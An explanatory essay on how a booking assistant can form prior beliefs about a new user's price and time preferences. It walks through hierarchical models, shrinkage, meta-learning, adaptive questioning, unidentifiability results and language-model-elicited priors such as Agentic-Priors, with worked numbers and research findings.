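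With status goods, a high price is part of what the buyer wants. Someone may buy a $5,000 watch because other people know what it costs, a habit that the economist Thorstein Veblen named conspicuous consumption in 1899. If every shop cut the price to $50, the watch would lose its appeal for this buyer. But the same buyer would probably accept a private discount of $1,000, since nobody else would find out. They want the public price to be high but would still prefer to pay less themselves. A model with a single price feature can't represent both preferences, and if it learns only from the purchase, it may wrongly predict that the buyer prefers to pay more.

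A person buying a gift often has an amount in mind. Someone who asks for "a present for a colleague, around $40" may reject a $15 scarf because it looks stingy and a $90 one because it would embarrass the colleague. No single weight on price can describe this, since satisfaction rises up to about $40 and then falls. Some evidence also suggests that people are more generous when they pay for others. Jung, Nelson, Gneezy and Gneezy (2014) gave people a university mug and let them decide what to pay. Those told that the previous participant had paid for their mug, and that their own money would cover the next person's, paid more than those invited to pay what they wanted. They also gave higher estimates of what other people were paying, which accounted for part of the effect. A giver who finds the same scarf at $40 and $30 can still buy the cheaper one, unless the colleague will see the price.

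When an employer pays, the fare costs the traveller nothing, so their price weight may be zero up to the company's spending limit. It could even look positive if more expensive tickets earn more airline points. Choice modellers can account for people who ignore cost, but Hess points out that a model written in terms of willingness to pay can't represent them, because that would mean dividing by zero. The employer still prefers the cheaper of two identical seats, so the assistant has to know whose money it is spending. When the data show who pays, Arcanjo and colleagues include this in the traveller profiles they give to a language model. One profile describes a woman commuting in Switzerland who is "paying their own fare".

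In urgent and medical purchases, people mostly still prefer to pay less, but the importance of other factors changes. A parent whose child has a fever at midnight will pay $14 for medicine at the only open pharmacy, even if a shop across the road will sell it for $8 in the morning. The same parent would still have reason to choose the cheaper of two identical boxes on the pharmacy's shelf. An assistant would be wrong to assume that the parent will pay only as much as usual to avoid a few hours' wait. However, a patient whose insurance charges a fixed $10 for any prescription has no financial reason to prefer the drug with the lower list price. And when patients can't judge a treatment, they can again treat price as a sign of quality, as in the wine example.

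These exceptions don't justify going back to a uniform prior. In the earlier example with six possible users, prior odds just above 1.68 to 1 were enough for the assistant to book the cheaper flight, and buyers who want to pay more would have to be very common to bring the odds below that. The exceptions also tend to come with visible signs, such as a work account, a gift message or a pharmacy's name, so an assistant can use a different prior in those cases and keep the general one for the rest.

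### A tight budget or a taste for thrift

The reason someone cares about price can matter even when the estimate of how much they care is right. Suppose a student and a habitual saver each earn $20,000 a year, and each would pay up to $75 to leave after 8 a.m. Offered Thursday's flights, both choose Delta at $200 over American at $320, because American's later departure costs $120 more. If their other weights also match, they will choose any given flight with the same probability, whatever the options. Since their incomes are the same too, neither income nor any number of past purchases can distinguish them.

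Then both get jobs that pay $80,000. The student chose cheap flights only because they were short of money, so suppose that their price weight follows Hess's formula with a λ of −0.5. Their income has quadrupled, which halves the price weight and doubles their willingness to pay from $75 to $150, so they now take the American flight. The saver dislikes spending itself, whatever their income, so their λ is zero. They would still pay only $75, and they stay with Delta. An assistant that learned "prefers cheap flights" from years of both people's bookings will now choose the wrong flight for the student.

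The difference shows up only in choices the user makes after the change, or in something they say, such as "I can't afford that until I start work". A designer also has to put income in the right part of the model. Hess shows that if income multiplies every weight, not just the weight on price, it cancels out of willingness to pay. Under such a model, the raise could make the student's choices more or less predictable, but a later departure would still be worth $75 to the student.

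### How well do people judge what others will pay?

Designers who write a prior by hand rely on their own sense of what other people would pay, and there is good evidence that it is biased. In *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay*, Frederick (2012) had marketing students bid privately for ten products and then estimate the median bid for each. Their estimates were 40% too high on average. Rewarding accurate estimates didn't remove the bias. It also appeared among business students, picnickers in Boston and a broad online sample of Americans, according to a press summary, *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay for goods* (2011).

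The error seems to be specific to spending money. When Frederick asked how many pencils people would sharpen to earn a product, participants no longer thought that others would sharpen more than they would. They also didn't overestimate the prices at which others would sell. Frederick took the pencil result to mean that many people fail to appreciate how others feel about spending, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed. Participants said that spending was more painful for them than for others, yet the size of this difference didn't predict how much they overestimated what others would pay.

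Part of the answer may be that people think others are richer than themselves. In one experiment in *Why do we overestimate others’ willingness to pay?*, 190 people recruited online estimated on average that 61% of the other participants had more money than they did. Those who gave higher estimates were also more likely to think that others would pay more for a product, although this explained only about 4% of the variation. A later experiment found that the link was causal, because changing people's beliefs about others' income changed their estimates of what those others would pay.

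The overestimation itself is well supported. In an experiment by Kurt and Inman, reported by PsyPost, buyers overestimated what other buyers would offer for a coffee mug by more than 20%. Jung, Moon and Nelson (2020), in *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others*, found the bias for enjoyment as well as payment across 12 studies with 17,594 participants. They argue that people estimate others' reactions from the general character of an experience, such as whether it is pleasant, and leave out the drawbacks they notice for themselves. Participants thought that someone who paid the same as they did would enjoy the experience more, and that someone who enjoyed it equally would pay more.

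These findings are consistent with people preferring lower prices, but they show that we underestimate how strongly others prefer them. The experiments didn't test flights, but a designer who made the same 40% error there would set the price weight about 29% too low. If a typical traveller would pay $100 extra to leave after 8 a.m., the designer would guess $140. The assistant would then book Thursday's $320 American flight for someone who would have preferred the $200 Delta one.

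In the last of their studies, Jung and colleagues prompted participants to consider the entire distribution of other people's preferences, which greatly reduced or removed the bias. A designer who has to give a probability to every price weight, including those of people who would pay almost nothing extra, does much the same and may guess better than one who pictures a typical customer.

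## How is a prior learned from other people's choices?

Records of what earlier travellers chose can replace a designer's guess about what travellers will pay. The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which gives each person their own weights and assumes that all of those weights come from a single population distribution. In the version that Arcanjo and colleagues describe, the distribution is normal:

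θᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here θᵢ lists the weights of traveller i, and the mean μ gives the average weight on each feature. The covariance Σ describes how much each weight varies from person to person, and which weights tend to rise and fall together. The software estimates μ, Σ and each traveller's weights at the same time, and N(μ, Σ) then serves as the prior for a new user. For one of their datasets, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the model to about 1,100 people in Switzerland, who each chose nine times between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed maglev line.

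### Shrinkage towards the average

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single number. Let w be the amount a traveller would pay to leave after 8 a.m., and suppose that across the population w has mean μ and standard deviation τ. The assistant has n noisy readings of this traveller's w, which average ȳ, and each reading has an error with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

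P(w | data) ∝ exp(−(w − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−n(w − ȳ)² / 2σ²)

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in w, so the posterior is also normal. It peaks where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(w − μ)/τ² + n(w − ȳ)/σ² = 0

Solving for w gives the estimate:

w = (μ/τ² + nȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Statisticians call one divided by a variance a precision, so this is an average of μ and ȳ, weighted by their precisions.

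Suppose the average traveller would pay $60, τ is $30 and σ is $60. The population mean then counts as much as σ²/τ² = 4 readings. For a traveller whose readings average $160, the estimate changes as follows:

| Readings | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $30 |
| 1 | $80 | $27 |
| 4 | $110 | $21 |
| 16 | $140 | $13 |

This pull towards the population mean is called shrinkage. On the Thursday in the first example, the 10 a.m. American flight costs $120 more than the 6 a.m. Delta, so the assistant would need seven readings of $160 before it booked American. It is this cautious because a single reading of $160 is usually partly chance. If the population figures are right, travellers who produce one would really pay $80 on average. But the caution also makes the assistant slow to recognise someone who really would pay $160.

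The spread τ also comes from the data. Travellers' averages differ partly because their tastes differ and partly because the readings are noisy, so the variance of those averages is τ² + σ²/n. Suppose 1,000 travellers give four readings each, and their averages have a variance of 1,800. Noise accounts for σ²/n = 3,600/4 = 900 of that. That leaves 900 for τ², so τ is $30. If the averages had a variance of 900, the estimate of τ would be zero, and the model would treat everyone as having the same taste.

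A real booking shows only which of the available flights the traveller chose, not a reading in dollars, so the likelihood is the formula for noisily rational choice and the posterior has no simple formula. Arcanjo and colleagues approximated it by drawing 6,000 random samples. The posterior still behaves in much the same way. It stays close to the population at first and depends more on the user's own choices as they accumulate. The method needs earlier users who resemble the new one and who faced a comparable decision, which a new product doesn't have.

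### What one preference reveals about another

The covariance lets an assistant learn about preferences it has never observed. Suppose travellers would pay $40 on average to save an hour, with a standard deviation of $20, and the amount they would pay to leave after 8 a.m. has a standard deviation of $30. If the two amounts have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 0.6 × 30 × 20 = 360. Dividing this by the variance of the late-departure amount gives 360/900 = 0.4, so each extra dollar a traveller would pay for a late departure raises the estimate of what they would pay to save an hour by 40 cents.

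After four readings in the table, the late-departure estimate had risen by $50. That raises the estimate for an hour saved by $20, to $60, even though this traveller has never had to choose between a short flight and a long one. The link comes from other travellers, because people who pay to sleep later also tend to pay to arrive sooner. This differs from explaining away, where two preferences are competing explanations for the same purchase.

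Arcanjo and colleagues measured how much the covariance contributes. Their hierarchical models generally predicted new users' choices better than priors written by a language model, which treated all the weights as independent and equally uncertain. When they gave the language model's prior the covariance from the hierarchical model, accuracy before the first choice changed by no more than two percentage points on any of the seven datasets, so the difference at that stage comes almost entirely from the mean. After users began making choices, the added covariance made learning faster on six of the seven datasets. On four of them, final accuracy came within about a percentage point of the full hierarchical model. Correlations between weights may explain only part of this improvement, since the covariance also records how widely each weight varies.

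### Learning a starting point instead of a distribution

A hierarchical model of this kind needs a list of features. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Xu, Ratner and colleagues wanted to infer rewards directly from images, so their reward function was a neural network that took in pixels. A network that flexible can fit a few demonstrations in countless ways, most of which fail in new situations.

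They dealt with this through meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. The aim is to find good starting parameters θ for the network. For each training task, the procedure takes a few demonstrations and moves the parameters a step in the direction that makes those demonstrations more probable:

φ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on these demonstrations)

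The step size is α, and the loss is low when the demonstrations are probable. The procedure then tests φ on other demonstrations of the same task and adjusts θ so that the adapted version would have done better. Over many tasks, θ becomes a reward function that a few demonstrations can turn into the right one.

When the model is a single number w instead of a network, this amounts to shrinkage. If the loss is half the squared distance between w and a reading of $160, a gradient step of size 0.2 from a starting value of $60 moves the estimate by 0.2 × $100, to $80. This matches the hierarchical model's answer after one reading. Xu and colleagues cite a general result that, for linear models, taking a few gradient steps from θ gives the most probable answer under a normal prior centred on θ, whose spread depends partly on the size and number of the steps. For deep networks this is only a rough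 approximation.

The first test of the method used small maps seen from above. A simulated expert walked to one of three objects, avoided the other two and preferred some kinds of ground, such as dirt over grass. The system received the expert's demonstrations on one map and then had to navigate another where the objects had moved. It did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects that had never appeared in training. A network trained from scratch needed 20 or more to match it.

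A harder test used first-person views of simulated houses. The system learned from 1,004 tasks and then got five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Method | Fetch an object, known houses | Fetch an object, new houses | Go to a place, known houses | Go to a place, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Started from one reward function fitted to all earlier tasks | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
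| Started from meta-learned parameters | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Meta-learned parameters before any demonstration | 6.0% | 4.3% | 35.3% | 34.6% |

Starting from a single reward function fitted to all the earlier tasks was worse than starting from scratch, so the benefit came from training θ to adapt. The last row matters more for a booking assistant, which needs a prior it can use immediately to book a flight for a stranger. The meta-learned starting point was nearly useless until it was adapted to a demonstration, because it was never trained to work well without one.

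The same idea has brought only small gains in predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled each user's reward function as a mixture of two shared ones and meta-learned the starting mixture. In a test on 1,287 people with about six conversations each, it predicted which answer a new user preferred 64.9% of the time, or 65.2% with a newer underlying model, though accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users stayed below chance. A single reward function for everyone scored 64.2%. Fitting each user's mixture without meta-learning scored 63.1%, which was worse than not personalising at all.

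*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports that meta-learning failed outright to transfer across users when it changed only a language model's prompt and not the model itself. The paper links this failure to a known risk of meta-learning, which is that training can find a shortcut that works for the training users without learning to adapt.

### Predicting preferences that nobody asked about

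A system called CAPE uses correlations between preferences much more directly. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built it for AI assistants that must decide how to answer a new user, for example how formal to be or whether to include worked examples. There are many such criteria, but each user in their tests cared about only two to four. If three of 15 criteria matter to a user, asking about five chosen at random would uncover only one of those three on average.

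CAPE does most of its learning before a new user arrives. It fits a simple form of linear regression, with about 12,000 parameters, to the complete preference profiles of earlier users to learn how each preference predicts the others. When a new user arrives, it asks about one criterion, uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of all the rest, and chooses the next question based on which preferences are still uncertain. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about, and a language model writes an answer to fit that profile.

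One test task was to explain why somebody might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asked two simulated users whether they wanted a conversational tone. One strongly did, so CAPE asked next about humour. The other strongly didn't, so it asked about formal definitions. CAPE found all three of each user's preferences. A system trained by reinforcement learning asked both users the same five questions, and found one preference for the first user and none for the second. That system had received only one score at the end of each training conversation, and this makes it hard to tell which questions helped.

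The full test covered four kinds of problem, with 50 simulated users for each problem. In the results below, 0 is the score of an answer written with no knowledge of the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
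| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise that CAPE averages 80.8 and reinforcement learning 68.5, but the population average, which uses no questions, already scores about 75.5. Most of CAPE's score therefore comes from knowing what people usually want, and its five questions add about five points. Without the correlations, the system stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked, so the gain depended on them. Choosing the questions carefully mattered less, since random questions did as well after six turns as CAPE's own did after five.

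The simulated users answered consistently and always knew what they wanted, so real users would probably be harder to predict. CAPE also needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a company with only click or purchase records doesn't have.

### How children learn that tastes differ

All of these methods assume that people want different things. Young children seem to have to learn this. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and goldfish crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked for some. Most children prefer the crackers. Of the 18-month-olds, 69% offered broccoli, but only one of eight 14-month-olds did. The rest offered the food they liked themselves.

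Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain the change with the same model that economists use for shoppers, which combines noisily rational choice with normally distributed weights. They compare a child who believes that everybody has the same preferences, which means a τ of zero in the hierarchical model, with one who believes that each person has their own. If the child thinks preferences are shared, they pool everyone's choices, and because children mostly see their own choices, the adult's taste for broccoli has little effect on what the child infers. A child who thinks preferences differ relies on what this particular adult did.

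With little evidence, it can be rational to believe that tastes are shared. Suppose that everyone is either a cracker lover or a broccoli lover, with equal probability, and picks their favourite 80% of the time. If a child and a parent both take crackers, that outcome is 1.4 times as probable if their tastes are shared as if they are separate. If one takes crackers and the other broccoli, the outcome is 1.6 times as probable if their tastes are separate. This is weak evidence, because one of them may not have picked their favourite. But if the child takes crackers three times and the parent takes broccoli three times, the ratio rises to 16.5. Families agree about most foods, so it may take a child many meals to see enough consistent disagreements. In simulations by Lucas and colleagues, the learner moved from believing that tastes are shared to believing that they are separate as observations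 accumulated. The simulations matched real children more closely when the learner started out 90% sure that tastes are shared.

Children also pay attention to the options that somebody passed over. In a study by Kushnir and colleagues, a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box, and children aged three and four then chose a toy for it twice. On average, they gave it the kind of toy it had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box held only red discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were discs, and 1.67 times when only 18% were. A puppet with no preference would take five discs about 3% of the time from the half-and-half box and about 0.02% of the time from the box with 18% discs.

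Lucas and colleagues set the population mean to zero, so their simulated child expects no taste to be more common than its opposite. In one experiment, real children favoured attractive toys more strongly than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that those toys may have had features most people like, and that a nonzero mean would capture this. Assuming that people prefer cheaper flights is the same kind of prior.

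### What no amount of choice data can settle

The hierarchical model, CAPE and the simulated child all assume that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. For example, somebody who always buys the cheapest version of everything may love thrift and be good at getting what they want, or they may love luxury and always pick the worst option by their own standards.

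The argument treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, if only by ignoring the reward function. Behaviour therefore doesn't exclude any reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An assistant that picks one of these reward functions and acts on it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

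The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such pair has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, which sets a rough minimum length. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply acts this way.
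- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person wants to do the opposite at every moment and always fails.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish the thrifty buyer from the incompetent one either. The two explanations are almost the same length, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs.

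A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it. Their theorems also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest program. Neither limitation helps the observer rule out the accounts that differ only by minus signs.

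The same problem affects a prior learned from other people's choices. With a β of 0.1 per dollar and a weight of −1 on price, a traveller takes a $200 seat over an identical $230 one about 95% of the time. With a β of −0.1 and a weight of +1, the probability is the same. If a designer reversed both signs for every traveller in a dataset, a hierarchical model would fit a million bookings just as well, but its weights would mean that travellers want to pay more. The designer can learn from the data how strongly price affects what people choose, but has to assume that β is positive to conclude that they *want* to pay less. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that people are competent at describing their wishes.

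### How much competence does an assistant have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann, like everyone else, don't seriously believe that the buyer loves luxury and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. They point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what people want. Assuming that buyers usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed signs.

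Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions of about this strength. Noisily rational choice is too simple a model to explain many human mistakes. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer shouldn't conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep and missing deadlines. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

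The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged risks, and half also acted somewhat randomly. The table shows the share of the available reward an assistant would collect by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over the 12 agents.

| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
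|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With an optimal demonstrator, the system in that row correctly predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the system that started from a near-optimal planner. Yet the more accurate system inferred almost nothing about the demonstrator's goals. Assuming at the start that the demonstrator was roughly competent was enough to fix this.

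Learning the biases had a drawback, however, because the neural network was only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour. With the five biased demonstrators that didn't act noisily, it collected 87.5% to 98.9% of the reward and beat both learned versions every time. It did much worse with some of the noisy demonstrators, collecting as little as 8.7%. The modest assumptions therefore worked in these simulations, but learning the demonstrators' biases was worthwhile mainly when the assumption of optimal behaviour was badly wrong. Shah and colleagues didn't test real people, and they admit that people may have different biases in different tasks.

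Assuming that travellers are approximately competent lets a booking assistant determine whether they like or dislike high fares, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most travellers share. Suppose many people take a $200 fare and then pay $60 for a bag because they overlooked a $230 fare that included one. Each of these bookings makes a low advertised fare look more important to travellers than it is. Averaging over more people removes individual slips but not shared mistakes, so a model fitted to a million such bookings will represent the mistake as a preference and apply it to every new user.

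## Can a language model supply the prior?

A hierarchical model learns from earlier users' choices, which a new service doesn't have. A language model might supply the prior instead. Its training text contains a great deal about how people trade money against time and comfort, so a designer can ask it what a typical traveller wants before anyone has booked.

The most direct approach is to ask the language model for the weights. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) did this for medical predictions in *AutoElicit*. They gave a language model 100 differently worded descriptions of the same task, and each time it returned a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. They then combined the answers into one prior. They tested the method on private data from home sensors, which the language model couldn't have memorised. With this prior, a model for detecting urinary tract infections in people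 with dementia needed fewer labelled examples, so it reached good accuracy more than six months sooner than with a prior centred on zero.

Weights are harder to ask for when people are choosing between products, because weights have no natural units and a question like "What is this traveller's weight on time?" has no single right answer. Agentic-Priors, a method by Arcanjo and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking for amounts of money instead.

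### From an hour saved to a weight on time

For the Swiss travel data, the prompt describes the traveller and the three options (train, car and Swissmetro, a proposed maglev line), then asks for three amounts in Swiss francs. The first is how much the traveller would pay to save an hour. The second and third are how much extra they would pay to take the train or the car, respectively, instead of Swissmetro if the time and cost were the same.

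Suppose the language model answers 30 francs for the hour and −10 for the train, which means that the traveller would pay 10 francs more for Swissmetro. If each franc of cost has a weight of −1, each minute has a weight of

−30 / 60 = −0.5

A train that takes 150 minutes and costs 60 francs then scores −60 − 75 − 10 = −145. A Swissmetro trip that takes 75 minutes and costs 90 francs scores −90 − 37.5 = −127.5, which is 17.5 francs higher.

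This calculation shows which option the traveller prefers, but not how reliably they will choose it. Arcanjo and colleagues fix the reliability by convention. They divide all the weights by the standard deviation of the costs in the survey, so that a cost difference of one standard deviation is worth one unit of score. If that standard deviation is 50 francs, Swissmetro's lead becomes 17.5 / 50 = 0.35, and the traveller chooses it over the train with probability

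1 / (1 + exp(−0.35)) = 0.59

The method also measures each feature in units of its own standard deviation. The final weight on cost is always −1. If travel times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the final weight on time is −0.5 × 60 / 50 = −0.6.

To form the prior, the method centres a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on each of these weights. The researchers chose that standard deviation using data from 100 Swiss travellers and kept it for every other dataset. It leaves about a 16% chance that the weight on cost is positive, which is high given how few people prefer higher prices, but it also lets a few real choices move the estimate. The system then updates the prior with Bayes' rule and the formula for noisily rational choice.

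For the credit card dataset, in which the fees and interest rates are disguised, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead of giving an amount of money.

### Predicting a stranger's choices

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 held-out users from each. Their main language model was Qwen3-32B, which is small enough that running it for every new user takes little compute. They compared the method with an uninformed prior, which centres every weight on zero, and with AutoElicit, which they adapted to choices between products. The table covers five of the datasets and shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choice before seeing any of their other choices. "Details" are facts about the user such as age, income or car ownership.

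| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit with details | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors with details | Hierarchical model with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 45.7% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Chinese car buyers | 36.3% | 44.7% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| American beer shoppers | 35.1% | 35.3% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
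| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With user details, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gain, in London, is partly due to a weak baseline, since random guessing among the four travel options would have scored 25%. A prior centred on zero assumes people are as likely to like long walks as to dislike them, so a two-hour walk is the best option about half the time.

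Given only the task, AutoElicit scored 69.3% on the Swiss data, significantly more than the 62.5% for Agentic-Priors. Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate on the London, beer and electric car datasets, and the other three comparisons were inconclusive.

Accuracy measures only whether the most probable option was the one the user chose. The researchers also measured log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the method gave to the user's actual choice. A method that gives that choice a probability of 0.5 has a log-loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. By this measure, AutoElicit was worse than the uninformed prior on six of the seven datasets. On electric cars, its log-loss was 1.28, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss between the two cars.

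Agentic-Priors had worse log-loss than the uninformed prior only for Chinese car buyers, and only when the language model received details about the buyer (1.15 against 1.10). The difference wasn't statistically significant. With the task description alone, the log-loss was 1.08. Adding user details also lowered accuracy on credit cards by about three points, so more information about a user doesn't always produce a better prior.

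Seven other open-weight models had broadly similar accuracy on the datasets where the researchers tried them. The main exception was Gemma-3-12B, an older model whose estimates of amounts of money were implausibly large. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on both datasets that involved money. A designer could catch errors of this size by checking the amounts before using them.

### Why not let the language model do the updating?

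A simpler system would give the language model the user's past choices and ask it to predict the next one. Arcanjo and colleagues tried this with the same language model. With no past choices, this system was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors, and it was never significantly better. On four datasets, the gap widened as the number of choices grew.

Language models often fail to apply what they know when they predict directly. Capstick and colleagues inferred the weights implied by GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions and found that many were close to zero, even though the same model gave informative weights when asked for them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that a range of language models, tested without reasoning, didn't perform accurate Bayesian updates in either of two test environments. A separate learner applies Bayes' rule exactly or nearly exactly, and a designer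 can inspect its weights.

The same division of labour works for recommendations. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores a new comment's appeal from its text. The system converts the score into imaginary clicks and non-clicks, as if some users had already seen the comment, then adds the real ones every hour.

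### How many surveyed users is the prior worth?

A company could also survey some customers and fit a hierarchical model to their answers. To find out how large a survey it would need, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted such models to random groups of two to 400 people. They found the group size at which the hierarchical model began to outperform the language-model prior.

Measured by log-loss, the prior was worth about 6 surveyed users for Chinese cars, 7 for American cars, 10 for Swiss travel, 12 for credit cards, 18 for both London travel and electric cars, and 38 for beer. Measured by accuracy, it was worth at most about 6 users on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. The log-loss figure for Chinese cars is above zero, even though the prior did worse there than no information, because hierarchical models fitted to data from a handful of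 people can be badly overconfident.

The language model's prior is worth so little because it supplies estimates of the average weights, which even a small survey can estimate well. When both priors had the same spread, the averages from a survey of 25 people matched or beat the language model's in log-loss on every dataset. A new service that can survey a few dozen customers should therefore do so, and use the language model's prior until the answers arrive.

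The prior also soon matters less as the user makes choices. On the London, beer and electric-car data, the uninformed prior matched the language model's prior in accuracy after a single observed choice, although a difference in log-loss remained.

Other researchers have found that language models' priors are worth similarly little data on different tasks. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to estimate 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. The priors were worth about five random samples from the population. But about 70% of the time, five samples gave a better estimate when combined with the prior of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, than when combined with an uninformative prior.

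*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) examined survey answers simulated by language models. Generating thousands of answers only gives a more precise estimate of what the model would say, which may differ from what people would say. The researchers therefore looked for the largest number of simulated answers whose margin of error still usually contained the human average. After adjusting for a safety margin, they estimated that the best model, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people on questions of social opinion. On school mathematics, all eight models were worth about 20 pupils or fewer.

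### Knowledge of the task, not the traveller

Most of the value of Agentic-Priors comes from knowing what people in general want from a train or a car. On five of the seven datasets, the prior was worth about the same number of surveyed users with or without details about the individual. Details did raise accuracy by 15 points in London, where they included whether the person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass. These facts largely determine how someone can get around.

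*Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. The researchers described imaginary drivers and had the model rank 13 ways to make a trip, which differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. Its rankings implied that saving an hour was worth $7.92 on average, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from a study of real people. But raising the driver's wage from $15 to $50 an hour raised that value only from $6.74 to $8.77. The value real travellers place on time rises more steeply with income, and the effect of income differs between business trips, commuting and other travel. In GPT-4o's rankings, the effect was much the same for each. An assistant that relied on GPT-4o would therefore spend too much of a low-paid traveller's money to save time.

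The average can also be wrong. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), language models acting as travel assistants made choices that generally implied a higher willingness to pay than people have, although some prompts shifted the figures. Frederick found that people also overestimate what others will pay.

Richer information about the individual may help. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave language models detailed survey records on 500 Germans, and the best version predicted the respondents' answers to other questions with 78.8% accuracy. But a service with this much information about a user isn't really facing a cold start.

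### Overconfident ranges

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount. These ranges could have replaced their fixed spread, but they were far too narrow. With the Swiss data, six observed choices lowered the log-loss only from 0.88 to 0.84 using the model's ranges, compared with 0.85 to 0.62 using the fixed spread. The researchers had to widen the ranges about 16-fold for the system to learn as quickly as it did with the fixed spread, and this made its predictions before the first choice much worse.

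The shrinkage formula shows why narrow ranges are so harmful. In the earlier late-departure example, the population average counted as much as four readings of the traveller's own behaviour. With a standard deviation 16 times smaller, it would count as much as 4 × 16², or 1,024 readings. The assistant might never learn that a traveller who would pay $160 differs from everyone else.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't give a better range. The researchers collected eight answers per user and used the variation between them as the spread, but that spread was also too narrow. The variation came from randomness in how the model generates text, which has little to do with how much travellers differ.

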